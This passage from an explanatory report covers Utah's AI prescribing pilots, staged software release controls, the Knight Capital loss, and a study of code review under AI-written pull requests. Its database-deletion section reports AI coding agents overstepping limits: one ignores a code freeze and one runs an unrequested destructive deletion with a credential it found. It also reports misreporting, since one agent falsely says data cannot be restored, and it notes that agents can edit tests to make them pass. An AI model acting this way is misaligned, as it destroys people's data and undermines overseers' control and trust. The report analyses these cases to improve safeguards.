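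### Other pilots and federal action

Utah has approved further pilots with similar phases, including one run by the company Legion that renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* says that the pilot excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and that the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests before renewal. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". That could mean three eight-hour working days, which is far too long for a suicidal patient unless the AI also directs the patient to emergency help at once.

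Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has issued first prescriptions as well as renewals, though only for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. They then spot-check at least 10% a month. Even if the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which is easier to accept when the likely harm is dry or peeling skin. HealthDay also reports that Nolla met the Medical Licensing Board before approval and that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's pilot would be more convincing with the same arrangement.

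Another pilot, by August AI, will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions and needs written approval before reducing human oversight. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment.

The law firm Hooper Lundy describes Utah's programme as the first in the country to authorise autonomous renewals by AI, and no other state appears to have started a comparable pilot since. Doctronic has talked to officials in Arizona, Texas and Missouri, and its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have regulatory relief programmes similar to Utah's. By contrast, Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* reports that some states have passed laws to ensure that only humans hold professional licences.

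The federal position on AI prescribing is unsettled. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's agreement suspends only state enforcement, so the FDA or a later administration could still object. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved or cleared it.

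The federal health department has asked for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, with comments due by 23 February 2026, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The department's research agency, ARPA-H, is also funding work on AI agents that manage heart disease. Such agents may need to adjust doses, which Doctronic's AI isn't allowed to do.

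## Changes to production software by AI agents

A software release is easier to reverse than a dose of medicine, but an agent with access to live systems can also delete data, and reinstalling the previous version doesn't restore it.

### A controlled release, step by step

Suppose a coding agent changes how a booking service calculates refunds. A careful company would release the change in this order:

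1. **Reviewed change.** The agent submits a pull request, a proposal to alter the main copy of the code. A reviewer reads the changed lines before they go in.
2. **Automated tests.** A separate service runs the changed program and compares its results with the correct ones, such as a full refund for a booking cancelled on the same day.
3. **Signed build.** A build service turns the code into the program that the servers run and signs it. The signature ties the program to one exact version of the code.
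4. **Approval.** Someone other than the author allows the release.
5. **Small release.** The new version handles 1% of customers' requests, while the old one handles the rest. Engineers call this a canary release.
6. **Measurement.** Monitoring software compares the two versions' errors, speed and refund totals.
7. **Automatic rollback.** If the new version's figures cross a set limit, the release tool sends all requests back to the old version without waiting for a person.

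The software that stores and releases the code can enforce part of each step. The rest depends on people following convention.

| Step | What the platform can enforce | What remains convention |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed change | No merge without an approving review | The reviewer reads and understands the code |
| Automated tests | No merge until the tests pass | The tests cover what matters |
| Signed build | Servers refuse unsigned programs | Nobody signs builds from unreviewed code |
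| Approval | The author's account can't approve | The approver didn't instruct the agent |
| Small release | No full release without a small one first | The small share includes typical customers |
| Measurement | The tool compares chosen figures with limits | Someone chose the right figures |
| Automatic rollback | The tool restores the old version | The old version still works |

Most of these settings are off by default, and administrators can often bypass them. An assessor should inspect the settings and then try to release an untested change on a practice system. The assessor should also check whether the agent's credential has administrator rights, because an agent that can edit the settings can turn off every check in the middle column. The gate described earlier, which requires signed evidence of tests and reviews, is one way to prevent the agent from controlling the release decision.

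Testing and approval in particular become less reliable when an agent writes the code. A coding agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test, so changes to tests need a separate reviewer. Approval, like dual control of payments, adds little if the developer who instructed the agent also approves its code.

### Releasing to 1% of traffic or to all of it

Suppose the booking service receives one million requests an hour, the new version fails on 2% of the requests it handles, and the company detects the fault after 30 minutes. In a full release, the new version handles 500,000 requests in that time, and 10,000 fail. In a release to 1% of traffic, it handles 5,000 requests, and 100 fail.

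A slow reaction also costs less. Each extra minute before the rollback adds about 333 failures at full traffic and about three at 1%.

The drawback is that a small release can miss a rare fault. If none of the 5,000 requests fails, the rule of three from the previous section still allows a true failure rate of up to 0.06%, or 600 failures an hour at full traffic. Companies therefore usually widen a release in stages:

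| Share of traffic | Requests in 30 minutes | Failures from a 2% fault | Highest rate still plausible if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.006% |
| 100% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 0.0006% |

The monitoring also has to distinguish the fault from ordinary failures. If 0.5% of requests fail even when the software is fine, 5,000 requests will include about 25 failures. The 2% fault raises that to about 125, which is unmistakable. A fault that affects 0.1% of requests would add only five, which could easily be chance.

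These figures assume that the new version can harm only the requests it handles. But both versions normally share one database, so if the refund change deletes booking records, the few servers running it can delete every customer's bookings. A small release also can't reveal a fault in a program that runs only at the end of the month. And if the new version pays refunds twice without producing an error message, monitoring that counts only error messages will report a healthy release.

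### Knight Capital and the missing limits

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. No AI agent was involved, but the failures would have been the same if an agent had made the release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

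Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, but it never retested the function. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

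From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The staged installation resembled a canary release but probably tested very little, because the new programme's orders started only on 1 August.

On 1 August, between about 8 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails about an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

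After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight's loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion.

While the orders were still going out, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made things worse because those servers still contained Power Peg, and new orders carrying the flag now activated it there too. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle what other systems are now sending it. A company can check this beforehand by practising the rollback with current data.

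Since July 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers with direct access to exchanges to automatically block orders that would exceed preset customer or firm-wide capital limits, as well as orders that appeared to be erroneous or duplicates. Knight had no firm-wide limit connected to its order system. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

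Senior staff saw large positions building up in that account at the opening. But Knight's monitoring tool, which this report classes as logging only, showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when volumes were high.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It probably could have, but an enforced limit would have protected Knight better because it works whatever the cause. Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A rule that stopped the router once it had traded more shares than customers had ordered would have caught the fault almost at once.

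Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send wrong orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) says this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

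### What a rollback can't restore

Code is easy to restore because a release doesn't destroy the old version. The company keeps it in storage and only changes which version the servers run. Other effects of a release don't work that way:

- **Deleted data** comes back only if a copy exists somewhere the deletion didn't reach.
- **A leaked secret**, such as a password that the new version wrote into a public log, stays with whoever copied it. The company has to cancel the password and find out whether anyone used it.
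- **A sent payment** comes back only with another institution's help.

Changes to the structure of a database can be only partly undone. If a release deletes the column that holds customers' phone numbers, undoing the release restores the old program but not the phone numbers. Careful engineers split such a change into two releases. They first release code that no longer uses the column, and they delete the column weeks later, when nobody is likely to want the old version back.

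### Three databases that agents deleted

A release process controls only what passes through it. In the three incidents below, an agent deleted live data directly.

In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. He had ordered a code freeze, a period without changes, and had repeated his instructions in capitals eleven times. The agent had direct access to the database, and the app used the same database for testing and live data, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined.

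Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. A platform can enforce one by refusing all changes to the main copy of the code, but Lemkin could rely only on his instructions to the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that tools like Replit offer no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke the next one within seconds.

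The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he recovered the data and that the agent was wrong. According to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes. Someone with a deleted database should therefore check the provider's documentation or call its support staff before believing the agent.

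Few people disputed the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. According to Replit's documentation, the editor now uses a development database and the published app uses a separate one. This separation would have protected Lemkin's data. Another change was a mode in which the agent can only plan, but SaaStr doubts that it would enforce a freeze.

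**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the system, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's written rules barred destructive commands unless the user requested them.

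The agent found the credential in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Railway's website would have held the same deletion for a 48-hour grace period. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the grace period covered only deletions made through the website. Complete mediation would have required the grace period on both routes.

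PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars from its customers. Railway later recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also be delayed by 48 hours.

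The two companies disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would presumably have blocked this deletion, but none of the four token types Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of action, such as managing web addresses.

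Crane and Abdelwahab also differ about the backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disasters. Either way, the customer couldn't reach a recent backup when it needed one.

Crane relies heavily on the "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The deletion request and the token's permissions are much better evidence, and enough to show which checks were missing.

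In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, he writes that the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes whole computer systems. The command wiped the live systems behind his DataTalks.Club course platform. Terraform's cloud credential must therefore have covered those systems as well as the second website.

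Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the software could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. No check required separate approval before Terraform could delete a live database. The recovery snapshots were also deleted, although Grigorev later got the database restored.

Tom's Hardware blames poor supervision more than the agent. Claude had advised Grigorev against letting the two websites share one setup, but he decided that separate setups weren't worth the trouble and cost. The criticism of his decision is fair, but even when someone ignores good advice, one command should not be able to delete both the data and its backups.

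### Credentials, deletion delays and backups

All three owners eventually got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane lost their ordinary backups along with the data, and Lemkin was told his backups were gone. Three precautions would make recovery depend less on luck.

An agent needs a separate credential for each environment and kind of task. A credential for staging should fail in the live system, and one for releasing code should not be able to delete data. The company also has to look for credentials the agent could find by accident. PocketOS had not given its agent permission to use the token, but the token was in a file the agent could read. Searching those files for keys takes little time, and the company should cancel and replace any it finds.

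If its hosting provider doesn't offer narrow enough credentials, a company can put its own gate in front of the provider's interface and let through only harmless requests. Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" goes too far.

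A deletion delay makes data unavailable at once but destroys it only later. This helps if somebody hears about the deletion in time and the agent can't shorten the delay. Crane lost his database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company whose staff don't work weekends should choose a delay of at least four days and send notice of the deletion to someone who didn't start the task. If the company has to delete data quickly, for example after publishing customers' addresses by mistake, a person with a separate credential can do it.

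Delaying deletions doesn't protect data from being overwritten. If an agent replaces every customer's phone number with a blank, the database processes the change as an update, so the delay doesn't apply and only a backup can restore the numbers.

Backups should be kept in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. The program that makes them should be able to add new copies but not change or delete old ones. With daily backups, the company can lose up to 24 hours of bookings. Point-in-time recovery, which Replit offers alongside daily backups, can restore the database to a chosen moment.

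How long the company keeps each copy also matters. According to Railway's *Backups*, a documentation page from before the incident, daily copies last six days, weekly ones 27 days and monthly ones 89 days. If an agent damages some records and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily copy contains the damage, and the company has to go back to a weekly one. A company should also practise restoring its backups to find out whether they work and how long customers would have to wait.

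### What happens to review when output doubles

These precautions limit the damage from an agent that bypasses the release process. An agent that follows the process can also weaken it by submitting more changes, because people have to review all of them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times the earlier level. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

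Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI tools had raised output to about 1.46 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact figure is uncertain. The study found little sign that people had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

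The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but they couldn't keep up with the volume. About half of all pull requests were still approved without comment. Some of these approvals will have followed careful reviews of simple changes, but approval fatigue would look the same in the records.

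Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because the company would probably have had to undo much more of the AI-written code if it had often failed badly.

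A flat revert rate is weak evidence that the software was as safe as before. Engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they often fix the problem with new code instead. The study didn't measure outages, security holes or lost data, and a deletion like the one at PocketOS wouldn't appear as a revert. Even at the same revert rate, three times as many changes produce three times as many reverts, so failures increase. The authors warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

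The company is also unusual, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests reviewed by people was about eight percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use than for others. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it.

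In open-source projects, the amount of review a change made with AI receives varies with who submits it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. Pull requests submitted by an AI agent alone received more attention. Contributors who owned little of the project's code also had their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. These contributors' changes should get more scrutiny, because newcomers are less likely to notice when the AI has misunderstood the project.

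He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A good way to choose is by whether rollback can fully undo the change. A change to the colour of a button can go through automated review and a small release, since the company can undo it in minutes. A person should review any change that deletes data, alters the structure of a database, handles passwords or sends money. If 5% of the 310 pull requests were of this kind, people would have to examine about 16 closely, well below the 39 they were already commenting on before the increase.
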